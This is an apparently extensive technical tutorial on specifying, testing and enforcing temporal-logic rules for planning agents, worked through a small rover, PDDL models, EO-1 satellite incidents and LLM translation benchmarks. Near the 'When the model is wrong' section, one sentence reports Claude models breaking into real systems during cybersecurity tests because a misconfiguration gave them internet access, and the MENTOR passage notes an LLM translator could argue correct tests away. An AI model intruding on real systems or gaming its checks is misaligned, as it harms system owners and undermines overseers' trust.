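Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misunderstand LTL. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

The study had four rounds between 2020 and 2022. In the first, 90 students on a logic course answered translation questions and wrote new ones for each other. The most revealing questions became a survey for the next year's students and for researchers who already knew LTL, most of them from formal methods. In the last round, students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped distinguish slips from misconceptions.

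| Group | Wrong answers, LTL to English | Wrong answers, English to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Each researcher translated only two sentences into LTL, so the 28 percent comes from 58 answers. Still, every group did much worse at writing formulas than at reading them, which is a good reason for the back-translation in step 5.

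The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the rover, this omission would turn G (sample → F send) into sample → F send, which applies only at position 0. The rover has done nothing yet at position 0, so every run satisfies the formula. Other people applied the right-hand side of an "if-then" one step too late, or assumed that a light stays as it was unless the formula requires it to change. LTL has no such assumption, so nothing in the rover's four formulas keeps the arm stowed after the rover has stowed it.

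### Translation by language models

Language models can also write the formulas. Nearly all of their output is well-formed, but how often it is correct has changed a lot since 2024. That year, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) tested how well models turn English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL files. Its program converted each file into a graph of objects and facts, added any goal facts the file left implicit, and counted the file as correct if the graph exactly matched that of a reference file. GPT-4o's files were valid PDDL in 96.1 percent of cases and solvable in 94.4 percent, but correct in only 24.8 percent. About 70 percent of its files were therefore solvable but did not match the intended problem. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the planning domain did not use. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, was correct in 34.2 percent of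 cases.

Dantas and colleagues still cited these two figures in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe LLM agents, but current models do much better, at least at writing LTL. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

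| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to a robot that visits places and handles objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas of unfamiliar shapes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The two large models ran only once on each test. The mine rover is the closest to the small rover here. Its language is narrow, with 36 atomic propositions and eleven pattern families, but Claude Opus 5.5 still got about 17 of the 599 commands wrong.

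The mine rover's translator answers fixed questions about each command, such as whether it forbids a place and which one. A program then puts the answers into formula patterns, so every formula is well-formed. The translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, but it can be right only if the catalogue of patterns contains the rule the user means.

Accuracy depends heavily on how complicated the formula is. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) randomly generated 897 different formulas and described them in English. Without examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7 percent correctly and GPT-5.5 62.8 percent. Success fell as formulas grew larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered less. When the same kinds of formula appeared as commands to a robot moving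 between coloured regions, Opus 4.7 translated 48.4 percent correctly. The nested-formula test in the table uses data from this work, but the prompts and test items differ, so Opus 5.5's score of 74.0 percent does not cleanly measure progress.

Faults in the test caused some of these failures. Bayat and colleagues inspected the sentences that no model had translated correctly and rewrote many of them. They rewrote 29.3 percent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by more than nine percentage points. Random formulas are also harder than most mission rules. None of the rover's four rules has more than two temporal operators, so the higher figures are probably a better guide for rules like these.

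Models can mistranslate even simple rules. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, found that models handled most of their requirements well but often reversed the "if-then" in one of them. The same error in the rover's rule would give G (send → F sample), which requires a new sample after every transmission.

Bayat and colleagues guard against such errors by having a program translate each formula back into English using fixed grammatical rules. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the program's sentence. This is sensible because the explanation could repeat the misreading that produced the formula.

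### Checking formulas with a solver

A solver can run several tests without knowing what the writer meant. It can check whether any trace satisfies the formula. If none does, the agent cannot obey the rule. It can also check whether any trace satisfies the formula's negation. If none does, the agent cannot break the rule, so the rule is useless.

These checks are easy to set up but miss most errors in meaning. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas for 93.7 percent of its test sentences, and 86.2 percent were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8 percent were equivalent to the reference. So at least 58 percent of the outputs passed every check but had the wrong meaning.

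Even experts can misjudge whether a formula is satisfiable. Greenman and colleagues report that people often wrote (G red) U ¬red for a light, and they call this formula unsatisfiable. But a solver would accept it, because any trace that starts with the light off satisfies it. "Until" requires nothing of its left side if its right side is true immediately.

A rule can also hold only because the situation it covers never arises. A rover that never leaves the base satisfies G (sample → F send) because it never takes a sample. The formula is correct, but that run doesn't show whether the rover sends its samples. A tester should therefore use the solver to find a trace that satisfies both the formula and F sample, and check that the sample and the transmission appear as intended.

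The version without "always", sample → F send, is vacuously true on every run because it applies only at position 0, where the rover has not yet sampled. A solver can detect this if the tester adds the fact that sample is false at position 0, which makes the formula's negation unsatisfiable. Without that fact, the negation is satisfiable because a trace could begin with a sample and never send.

*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) describes a related fault called inherent vacuity, in which part of a specification has no effect on whether any system satisfies the whole. The paper also recommends removing assumptions about the environment one at a time. If the agent can still meet its requirements without an assumption, either the assumption is unnecessary or the rule meant to rely on it is written incorrectly.

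A rule can also be empty because of its assumption. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write rules for LLM agents as contracts, each with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee the agent must provide if the assumption holds. If the assumption can never be true, any behaviour satisfies the contract, so they check that some environment satisfies the assumption and that some behaviour satisfies the contract.

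### Finding rules that clash

Rules that can each be obeyed separately may be impossible to obey together. Suppose the designer adds a rule that the rover must keep its radio silent, G ¬send. The solver still finds a trace that satisfies all five rules, because the rover can avoid ever taking a sample. When the designer also requires the rover to take one, F sample, no trace satisfies all the formulas.

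With six formulas it is easy to see why, but with sixty it would not be. A minimal unsatisfiable core is a set of formulas that cannot all be true, although they could be if any one of them were missing. A simple way to find one is to remove each formula in turn and run the solver again. If the rest are still unsatisfiable, the formula stays out. If they become satisfiable, it goes back in. For the rover, the arm, sand and battery rules stay out, and this core remains:

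- G (sample → F send)
- G ¬send
- F sample

The core shows the designer which formulas conflict but not which one to change. Any two of these three formulas can be true together, so checking the rules in pairs would have missed the conflict.

The solver also has no information about the rover beyond these formulas. It treats "enough" as a statement that may be true or false at any position, with no connection to driving or sampling. It would accept a requirement to take five samples and send them all, although the rover's battery doesn't hold enough charge for that. Finding such conflicts requires a mission model. If the environment can also act against the agent, the designer needs to check whether the rules are realizable, meaning that the agent has a strategy that satisfies them whatever the environment does within the assumptions made about it.

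### Testing on example traces

To check whether a formula has the intended meaning, someone has to supply traces and say which ones the rule allows. It is best to do this from the rule in words, before looking at the formula, so that a mistake in the formula doesn't carry over into the examples.

Suppose a translator reads "send every sample" as "if the rover takes samples, it must send" and writes F sample → F send. This formula is well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, and clashes with none of the other rules. But a single transmission satisfies it, even one that the rover makes before it has collected anything. The table compares it with the two other faulty versions:

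| Trace | Correct verdict | F sample → F send | sample → F send | G (send → F sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule-keeping plan | allow | allow | allow | forbid |
| The same plan, stopped after stowing the arm | forbid | forbid | allow | allow |
| Drive to R and back, with no sample | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| Drive to R, send, drive to C, extend the arm, sample, stop | forbid | allow | allow | allow |
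| The rule-keeping plan, then back to C for a second sample | forbid | allow | allow | allow |

The correct formula, G (sample → F send), gives the correct verdict on every row. (The last trace also breaks the battery rule, which doesn't matter when testing the sending rule alone.)

The plan that keeps the rule is enough to expose the reversed "if-then", and the plan that stops early exposes the missing "always". But F sample → F send passes the first three tests, the ones most people would think of. Its error shows up only when a plan transmits before the first sample or takes a sample after the last transmission.

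A solver can help find such traces if two people or models translate the rule independently. It searches for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For F sample → F send and G (sample → F send), the shortest such trace is a "send" followed by a "sample". Someone who knows the rule can then say whether it allows this trace, without reading either formula. But if both translators make the same mistake, the solver will find no difference.

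Published patterns need these tests too. The catalogue by Menghi and colleagues includes Fair Visit, a pattern meant to keep the numbers of visits to different places within one of each other. Under its formula, a robot that has visited place 1 must not return there before visiting place 2. But the catalogue's example of a correct trace goes from 1 to 4 to 3 and back to 1 before it first reaches 2, so it violates the formula.

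### Automating the tests

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, automate much of this work for LLM agents that follow company procedures, such as those for booking travel. Their system turns a manual into formulas once, and a shield then uses the formulas to check the agent's tool calls. Three language-model agents produce the formulas:

- The translator reads the manual and the list of available tools, and writes LTL formulas along with limits on the values that the agent may pass to each tool.
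- The evaluator writes example traces from the manual and labels each one as compliant or not.
- The orchestrator coordinates the revisions and settles disputes by going back to the manual.

An ordinary program runs the formulas on the traces and reports every disagreement with the evaluator's labels. The translator can then revise a formula or argue that the label is wrong, in which case the evaluator reviews the label. The loop ends when the formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

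One rule in the example is that the agent must check the distance before it books a trip. A careless translation into a formula might leave out the route, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would also permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Testing the formula on a trace in which the agent checks one route and books the other would expose this error.

Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence that the formulas match the manual, but not proof that they capture every requirement. The evaluator may never write a trace that exposes an error. If it had written only the first three traces in the rover table, the loop would have accepted F sample → F send. The agents may also misread the manual in the same way, especially since Anand and colleagues used a single model, Claude Opus 5, for the loop. Because the translator can contest labels, it could also get a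 correct test removed by making a persuasive but mistaken argument. When Anand and colleagues used weaker models in the loop, the resulting formulas made the shielded agents less compliant.

Labels from elsewhere can also be wrong. Anand and colleagues found that the evaluator in SOP-Bench, a published benchmark for agents that follow procedures, accepted some incorrect traces because it did not check the values the agent had passed to its tools. For an agent that will run unsupervised, someone who knows the rules should therefore read the example traces and their labels, which is much easier than reading the formulas.

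## Building and checking the mission model

Planners and most tools that check plans rely on the mission model to connect the rover's rules to its battery and its movements. The model has to contain:

- the actions, with the conditions under which each one works and the effects it has
- the time each action takes
- the resources that actions use, such as battery charge or data storage
- exogenous events, which happen whether or not the agent acts, such as an orbiter passing out of range
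- the grounding of each atomic proposition

### An action model in PDDL

PDDL describes a mission action by action. Two of the rover's actions could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (road ?from ?to)
                     (>= (battery) 15))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
               (decrease (battery) 15)
               (when (not (stowed)) (drove-arm-out))))

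(:action sample
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at C) (not (stowed))
                     (>= (battery) 10))
  :effect (and (unsent) (decrease (battery) 10)))
```

The line that starts with "when" records when the rover has driven with its arm out, so that the arm rule can refer to it. The line does not stop the rover from driving that way.

The rover's state combines its place, arm position and battery level. Battery use is always a multiple of 5 units, so 21 levels from 0 to 100 are enough, giving 3 × 2 × 21 = 126 states. Starting at B with a full battery, the rover can reach 54 of them: nine battery levels at each of the three places, with the arm in either position. It can never be at B with 95 units, for example. Checking the goal and the rules also requires recording whether the rover holds an unsent sample, has sent one, has driven with its arm out and has crossed the sand.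 Each of these four yes-or-no facts doubles the count, for a total of 2,016 states. If a drive could use 18 units, the battery would need steps of one unit, and the model would have 9,696 states.

Models grow rapidly as missions get larger. Four drones on a grid of 25 cells already have 390,625 combinations of positions. Designers keep such models manageable by leaving out detail. In *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu ignore acceleration and model drones as moving in 60-second steps between points on a road network, spaced 1.5 kilometres apart along each road. They define a restricted zone as the set of points inside it, so if a road cut across the corner of a zone between two points, a plan could send a drone through the zone and still pass every check.

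### A timeline model

The PDDL actions above happen one at a time and have no duration. Timeline planning, which has had most of its practical use in space applications, describes each subsystem by a line of states over time. Umbrico (2019), in *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty*, defines such a line by its possible values, the values that may follow each one, the shortest and longest duration of each, and a tag that marks the values whose duration the planner cannot control. Here is a version for the small rover, with durations from Umbrico's own rover example:

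| Line | Allowed order | Duration (time units) | Outside the planner's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | at a place → driving → at a place | driving 19–37 | when a drive ends |
| Arm | stowed → extending → out → stowing → stowed | extending 3, stowing 3 | nothing |
| Arm, while out | out → sampling → out | sampling 7–18 | when sampling ends |
| Radio | idle → sending → idle | sending 11–32 | when sending ends |
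| Orbiter | in view → out of view → in view | in view 60–100, out of view 1–100 | everything |

Synchronization rules connect the lines:

- Every "driving" interval lies inside a "stowed" interval.
- Every "sampling" interval lies inside an "at C" interval.
- Every "sending" interval lies inside an "at R" interval and an "in view" interval.

In Umbrico's notation, the driving rule is a₀[position = driving] → ∃a₁[arm = stowed]. a₁ contains a₀. This rule is a mission constraint, while the other two describe what the rover can do, but all three have the same form. A designer should label each rule as a constraint or a capability, so that a later reviewer can tell which ones people chose and could change.

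This model includes a timing constraint that the PDDL version omits. A transmission may last 32 time units and the orbiter may stay in view for only 60, so the rover is certain to finish only if it starts within 28 units of the orbiter's appearance. The PDDL model would let the rover transmit whenever it is at R. A timeline planner can also leave exact times open until execution.

Timeline models have many small parts, and people make mistakes with them. In Umbrico's example of a valid plan, the rover's instrument goes from "sampling" straight to "unstowed", although the model allows only "placed" after "sampling". A program that compared the plan with the model would find this error immediately.

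### Mission models in space operations

In space operations software, "mission model" often means a simulation program. JPL's Aerie is open-source software for planning space missions, and NASA's *Introduction* lists Europa Clipper among its users. Aerie has been called PlanDev since version 4.0.0, according to NASA's *3.8.1 to PlanDev v4.0.0*. NASA's *Mission Modeling* explains that a PlanDev model defines how resources behave on their own over time and how activities change them. Background tasks called daemons produce changes that no activity causes. A designer could use a daemon to model the orbiter's passes or a heater that switches itself on in the cold.

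Each activity is a piece of Java code that can wait, start other activities and change resources. The simulator runs the code to determine how long the activity takes. This code can describe a spacecraft in more detail than a small set of states can. But simulating a plan produces a single trace, which shows only whether that plan breaks a rule.

Mistakes are also easy to miss in code. NASA's *Effect Model* describes a heater activity that subtracts the energy it uses from the remaining battery capacity, but the example code passes the energy used to a function named "set". Unless that function subtracts, the simulated battery would hold more charge the longer the heater ran.

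### Grounding the propositions

In a finite model, a labelling function lists which atomic propositions are true in each state. "Stowed" is true after the "stow" action because the designer defined the action that way. During a run, software has to determine from measurements whether "stowed" is true, and the designer has to specify the rule it uses. For example, "stowed" could mean that the arm's joint is within one degree of its resting position, its latch switch is closed, and both readings are less than two seconds old. For an LLM agent, "authenticated" could mean that the login tool returned success for this user in this session. The agent's own statement that it has logged in should not count.

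Sensors have errors, so the threshold in a grounding often needs a margin. If the battery gauge can read up to 3 units too high, "enough" should be true only when the reading is at least 33. The rule-keeping plan ends with 35 units, so it still passes. If the gauge can read up to 6 units too high, the threshold becomes 36 and no plan passes.

Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for underwater vehicles in currents. If designers assume currents that are too strong, no plan remains, and if they assume currents that are too weak, the vehicle may be lost. The method they describe calculates the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still meet its specification, and people then decide whether to launch in the present conditions. A simple version of this calculation works for the rover. It must make three drives that use d units each, plus a sample and a transmission that together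 use 20 units, and it may use at most 70 units in total. So 3d + 20 ≤ 70, and d can be at most about 16.7. If a drive on this ground may use 17 units, the rover is not guaranteed to keep the battery rule.

*Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005) describes two in-flight grounding errors on NASA's EO-1 satellite, which carried a planning agent that chose its own observations. In April 2004, the satellite finished preparing an image for analysis, but a bug in its time code made the step look like a failure, so the agent cancelled the analysis. In February 2005, an instrument cover closed as ordered, but the processor was too busy to register this, so the agent sent the command again.

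Both errors did little harm because the false reading was the cautious one. If the software had registered an open cover as closed, the agent could have turned an exposed instrument towards the Sun. Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one data source, such as an open/closed switch and a sensor that measures how far the cover has opened.

### How modelling errors show

Different errors leave different signs:

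| Error | Rover example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The model lets the rover sample with its arm stowed | The planner leaves out "extend", the sampling command fails, and no sample reaches Earth |
| Precondition too strict | The model demands 50 units before sending | The planner finds no plan that keeps the rules, although one exists |
| Optimistic cost | A drive costs 17 units, and the model has 15 | The gauge reads 83 after the first drive instead of 85, and the plan ends at 29 |
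| Wrong sensor | The arm's switch sticks at "stowed" | The log shows no violation while the rover drives with its arm out |
| Event left out | A heater switches on by itself and uses 10 units | The charge falls when no action explains it, and the plan ends at 25 |

The stuck switch is the hardest to find, because every program that reads the log gets the same false value. Finding it takes separate evidence, such as a photograph of the arm.

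On EO-1, modelling errors were the most common cause of anomalies. In July 2004, a scheduled image download did not start because the model required the transmitter's current and voltage to be at the right level before the agent switched it on. These readings are valid only once the transmitter is on. The ground testbed had no transmitter, and its simulation always supplied the "on" values, so the faulty precondition had passed every test.

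In January 2005, operators switched the transmitter on by hand for an unscheduled contact, an event outside the model. The model allowed the transmitter to go only from "off" to "on" or from "on" to "off", and the next planned contact began by switching it on. Since it was already on, the planner found a conflict and deleted that contact. The planner did not put the contact back after the operators switched the transmitter off again.

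### Reviews and tests

*Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the EO-1 team built the model from operating documents and had the satellite's engineers review it. The team then had the planner produce command sequences for past observations and compared them with the sequences the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. The team also compared the satellite's recorded telemetry with the model's predictions.

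The team started from a typical mission and varied its parameters from normal to extreme values. They couldn't test every case, because even with just one normal and one faulty value for each parameter, there were 2³⁶ combinations, or more than 68 billion, and each test took a few hours on average. In the first six months of testing, they simulated more than six years of operations.

Most of these simulations compared the agent's behaviour with the constraints in the planner's own model, so they could not show that a constraint was wrong. The team therefore wrote a separate safety monitor without using their knowledge of the planner's models. It checked the agent's commands against the satellite's safety and operating rules. The monitor could catch a dangerous mistake in the model, but it would not have caught the faulty transmitter precondition, which only made the agent do too little.

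### Searching for plans that break a rule

A model checker can search the model for sequences of actions that break a rule. If the search leaves out the goal, the checker will report sequences that no sensible planner would produce. For example, it could report that the battery rule fails because the rover can drive between B and R five times, which leaves it with 25 units. A designer who changes the model to prevent this may also block useful plans.

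Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, therefore count a sequence as a counterexample only if it reaches the goal, breaks the rule, and contains no actions that the goal could do without. If g is the goal and p must hold in every state, they give the model checker this formula:

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

A trace that violates the formula reaches the goal but breaks the rule p. The model blocks all actions once the goal is true, so violations after the goal do not count. A planner that supports PDDL3 constraints can run the same search if the designer adds the negation of the rule as a constraint and asks for a plan. If an exhaustive search finds no plan, every plan for that goal keeps the rule.

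Shrinah and Eder tried this on a cave-diving problem. A diver uses one oxygen tank for each swim and each photograph, and must never be away from the entrance without a full tank within reach. The goal is to photograph the first chamber and return to the surface. The results depended on how much of the goal they included:

| What the search required | Result |
|---|---|
| A broken rule | The diver enters with one tank, swims to the chamber and is stranded |
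| A broken rule and the photograph | The diver enters with two tanks, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| A broken rule and the full goal, with actions allowed afterwards | The diver completes the mission, dives again and is stranded |
| A broken rule and the full goal, with no actions afterwards | No counterexample |

The restricted search sometimes examines more states than an ordinary search. In tests on artificial models, this happened when a violation lay closer than the goal, because the restricted search had to continue until it reached the goal. When the model contained no violation, the model checker Spin examined fewer states with the restricted search because it could stop at the goal. The planner examined more once the goal was over three steps away, because the added constraint made its model larger.

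Blocking actions after the goal does not remove pointless detours before it. Suppose the rover drives to R and back to B, then follows its usual plan through R and reaches the goal with 5 units left. This plan is a counterexample to the battery rule under the formula, but not under Shrinah and Eder's definition, because the rover could leave out the first two drives. The tester must check separately whether deleting some actions leaves a valid plan. Among the rover's plans with nothing to delete, the lowest final charge is 35, so they all satisfy the battery rule.

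The definition also excludes the rover's rule-keeping plan, because this rover can drive with its arm out and doesn't need to stow it to achieve the goal. When the planner has to obey several rules, the test for each one should treat the others as part of the goal. For the battery rule, that means searching for plans that deliver a sample and obey the arm, sand and sending rules, but let the charge fall below 30.

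Each search covers one goal and one starting state, so an agent that replans halfway needs a new search from its current state. The method also assumes a planner that never includes unnecessary actions. LLM agents often include them, and any agent's run can stop before it reaches the goal. In these cases, a sequence that the restricted search excludes could happen, so the ordinary search is safer despite its false alarms.

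### When the model is wrong

A valid proof about a wrong model can give false assurance, as it would if the model assumed that the rover's drives use 15 units when they really use 17. A second solver would give the same answer because it would start from the same wrong figure. The harm is greater if the team drops other safeguards because of the proof, such as a monitor that compares predicted and measured charge during the run.

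Backup checks have the same weakness if they come from the same model. On EO-1, a program translated some of the planner's constraints into checks that ran just before each command. Cichy and colleagues give the example of calibrating an instrument. According to their text and the comment in the model, the instrument's cover must be open, but the constraint itself requires "closed", and so does the generated check. Whichever is correct, the check could not reveal the disagreement because it was generated from the constraint.

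A mission model can be wrong about whether the agent's surroundings are real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation.

### Updating the model

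EO-1's team corrected both transmitter errors by removing constraints from the model. Tran and colleagues say that removing the limits on switching was not ideal, but that it posed no risk to the satellite. In general, removing a constraint allows new plans, and an earlier proof did not cover those. The effect of a change depends on what the proof established:

| Change to the model | Proof that no plan breaks a rule | Proof that a rule-keeping plan exists |
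|---|---|---|
| Remove a precondition | Repeat | Still holds |
| Add a precondition | Still holds if it covered all plans | Repeat |
| Lower a battery cost | Repeat, since longer plans become affordable | Still holds |
| Raise a battery cost | Repeat | Repeat |
| Add an outside event | Repeat | Repeat |
| Change a grounding | Repeat | Repeat |

Adding a precondition can invalidate a goal-constrained proof, because it can make an unnecessary action necessary. Suppose stowing the arm used 10 units of charge. The original search would omit stowing and find a lowest final charge of 35. If the designer then made "stowed" a precondition of driving, every plan would have to include stowing, and the plan through R would end with 25.

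Software can also learn parts of a model from logs, but logs record only what the agent has done. If the rover has always stowed its arm before driving, a learning program may conclude that it cannot drive otherwise, because a rule the rover obeyed and a limit of its hardware would produce the same logs. Rare events also take many observations to rule out. If drives are independent, the rover would need 29 in a row without an 18-unit drive to rule out a 10 percent chance of one with about 95 percent confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

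An agent may have to update its model when nobody is available to repeat the proofs. One solution is to prove the rules in advance for a range of values. The rover's plan satisfies the battery rule if a drive uses 12 to 16 units of charge, so the rover can revise its estimate within that range without invalidating the proof. If it measures 17 units, the proof no longer applies, and the rover must recheck the rest of its plan from its current charge.

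## Making a planner produce only plans that obey the constraints

Once designers have a mission model and tested formulas, they can build the formulas into the planner's search so that every plan it returns satisfies them. The methods for doing this assume that each action has one known outcome. If the environment can respond in different ways, the agent needs a strategy instead of a single plan.

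### Searching the model and the rules together

The rover's place, arm position and battery level don't show whether it is carrying an unsent sample. A planner that tracks only these three things therefore can't tell whether the sending rule holds. An automaton adds the missing memory. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard method, which for a mission that ends comes down to four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton.
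2. Combine the automaton with the mission model into a product, which tracks the state of both.
3. Search the product for a path from the start to an accepting state, meaning one in which the automaton counts the formula as satisfied.
4. Read the plan off the path.

The rover's goal and its sending rule together are F sample ∧ G (sample → F send). This formula needs an automaton with three states:

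| State | Meaning | After "sample" | After "send" | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | No sample taken yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Carrying an unsent sample | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (accepting) | Every sample sent | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The planner does not have to track anything extra for the arm, sand and battery rules, because each is either unbroken or permanently broken. The automaton represents a broken rule by a rejecting sink, a state that no run can leave, so the planner can delete every step that leads into a sink.

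A state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. Taking action a leads to (s′, q′), where s′ is the next state in the model and q′ is the automaton's next state after reading a and s′. The model has 126 states, so the product has at most 126 × 3 = 378. The search finds this path, written as place, battery and automaton state:

(B, 100, 0) → drive → (R, 85, 0) → drive → (C, 70, 0) → extend → (C, 70, 0) → sample → (C, 60, 1) → stow → (C, 60, 1) → drive → (R, 45, 1) → send → (R, 35, 2)

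This is the rule-keeping plan. Without the rules, a search for the cheapest plan would return the route over the sand.

If the rover takes only lawful actions, it can reach just 50 of the 378 states. Two of these are accepting, both at R with 35 units, and only 12 of the 50 can lead to either. So there is exactly one lawful way to complete this mission, apart from needless arm movements. The other 38 states are dead ends, although the rover has broken no rule in any of them. One is the state after a second sample at C, with 50 units left. The automaton alone isn't enough to identify it as a dead end, because it doesn't track how many units driving and sending will use.

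For plans that end, the automaton should read the initial state first and then the state after each action. In Tumova and colleagues' definition, it instead reads the state that the agent is leaving. This makes no difference on an endless run, but a plan that ends would finish before the automaton had read its last state, so the rover's final "send" would not count.

A mission without an end, such as a patrol, needs a different kind of automaton, called a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The planner therefore searches the product for a "lasso", a path that leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. The robot follows the path once and then repeats the cycle forever. If the product contains no lasso, no plan in the model satisfies the formula, just as no plan works for the rover if a complete search finds no accepting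 state.

### How large the search can become

The rover's automaton is tiny, but automata can grow very fast. A deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each input, can be doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf formula. A Büchi automaton for an LTL formula is exponential in the worst case, though Tumova and colleagues note that it is usually much smaller in practice. A rule of the form "whenever x, eventually y" needs only two states, but ten unrelated rules of this kind can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each paired with every state of the mission model.

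The planner can generate each product state only when the search reaches it, so it never has to build the many states that the search doesn't reach. This is also why planning with LTLf constraints can stay PSPACE-complete, and so need only polynomial memory, despite the huge automata.

### Compiling the rules into an ordinary planning problem

If the automaton can be made part of the planning problem, there is no need to write a special search program. A compiler adds facts for the automaton's states and changes the actions so that they update these facts. Any planner that supports the resulting language features can then solve the problem, even if it wasn't designed to handle temporal rules.

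Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, present a compiler of this kind. It adds a fact called "valid", which is true at the start and which the goal requires. Any action that drives an automaton into its sink deletes "valid", and no action can restore it. A similar compilation of two of the rover's actions could look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (road ?from ?to)
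                     (>= (battery) 15))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
               (decrease (battery) 15)
               (when (not (stowed)) (not (valid)))
               (when (< (battery) 45) (not (valid)))))

(:action send
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (at R) (>= (battery) 10))
  :effect (and (decrease (battery) 10)
               (when (< (battery) 40) (not (valid)))
               (when (q1) (and (not (q1)) (q2)))))
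```

The goal becomes (and (valid) (q2)). The 45 comes from a calculation called regression. The battery rule requires at least 30 units of charge after a drive, but PDDL evaluates a "when" condition before the action takes effect. A drive uses 15 units, so the battery must hold at least 45 before it. The designers still keep the original rules in a separate file, and a program generates these additions.

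A rover with its arm out can still drive in this model, but driving makes the goal unreachable. Many planners estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never delete facts. Even under this assumption, no action can restore "valid" after the drive, so the estimate becomes infinite and the planner abandons the branch. These estimates help less with the second sample because they usually also ignore the battery charge that actions use, so the planner has to try the remaining actions before it recognises the dead end.

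Some older compilers insert bookkeeping actions between the real ones to update the automaton. Zaman and Neary avoid these because they change the meaning of "next" if they count as steps of the trace. Their compiler also works for robot planners that generate grasps, positions and trajectories during the search. Earlier compilers could not handle such planners because they needed a complete list of objects in advance. But the temporal rules can refer only to the discrete facts of the task, not to those the geometric generators produce.

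Having many objects also causes problems in ordinary planning, because some compilers write out every rule and action for every combination of objects. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* presents two compilers that avoid this, LiftedTCORE and LCC, and compares them with TCORE, which writes out every combination. On 140 problems whose constraints named particular objects, planners solved 133 with each of the new compilers and 132 with TCORE. Writing out every combination therefore made little difference to the number of problems solved, even though the set included problems with many objects.

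### Rewriting the formula during the search

Formula progression does without an automaton. After each action, the planner rewrites the formula into what the rest of the plan still has to satisfy. Bacchus and Kabanza built a planner, TLPlan, around this idea. The main rules replace each formula as follows, where φ′ is what remains of φ after the current state:

| Formula | What remains |
|---|---|
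| An atomic proposition | true or false |
| X φ | φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ) |

The rover starts with the formula F sample ∧ G (sample → F send). Driving leaves this formula unchanged. Taking a sample changes it to F send ∧ G (sample → F send), and sending the sample changes it to G (sample → F send). These three formulas correspond exactly to the three automaton states, but the planner computes each one only when it needs it. If the rover drives over the sand, G ¬sand becomes "false" and the planner drops that partial plan. When a plan ends, any remaining "eventually" counts as unmet, and any remaining "always" counts as satisfied.

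Progression suits long formulas when a typical plan exercises only a small part of them, but the planner has to simplify formulas as it goes. For example, a second sample gives F send ∧ F send ∧ G (sample → F send), and a planner that doesn't remove the duplicate F send will treat this as a new state and search it again.

Planners can also use temporal formulas as advice, for example to reject plans that fly a helicopter back to where it has just been. TALplanner uses such formulas to cut off partial plans. In *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009) describe how it generates missions for a 3.6-metre helicopter, with planning services running on an onboard 1.4 GHz computer with one gigabyte of memory. They tested the system on a disaster mission, finding injured people and delivering supplies,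 both in real flights and in simulations with the real hardware. The planner and the program that monitors the flight use the same logic, so software can extract the conditions to monitor from the plan.

### Optimising over measured quantities

The methods described so far need a finite model. For a drone whose position and speed vary continuously, designers can instead turn STL formulas into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are continuous and others must be whole numbers, often 0 or 1.

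Some rules are easy to translate. If b(t) is the rover's charge at time step t, the battery rule is just b(t) ≥ 30 for every t. Choices are harder. Suppose the sand is a rectangle between x = 10 and x = 20 and between y = 0 and y = 5. At each step the rover must be to the left of it, to the right, below or above. With a very large number M and four variables z₁ to z₄ that are each 0 or 1, the rule becomes:

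- x ≤ 10 + M(1 − z₁)
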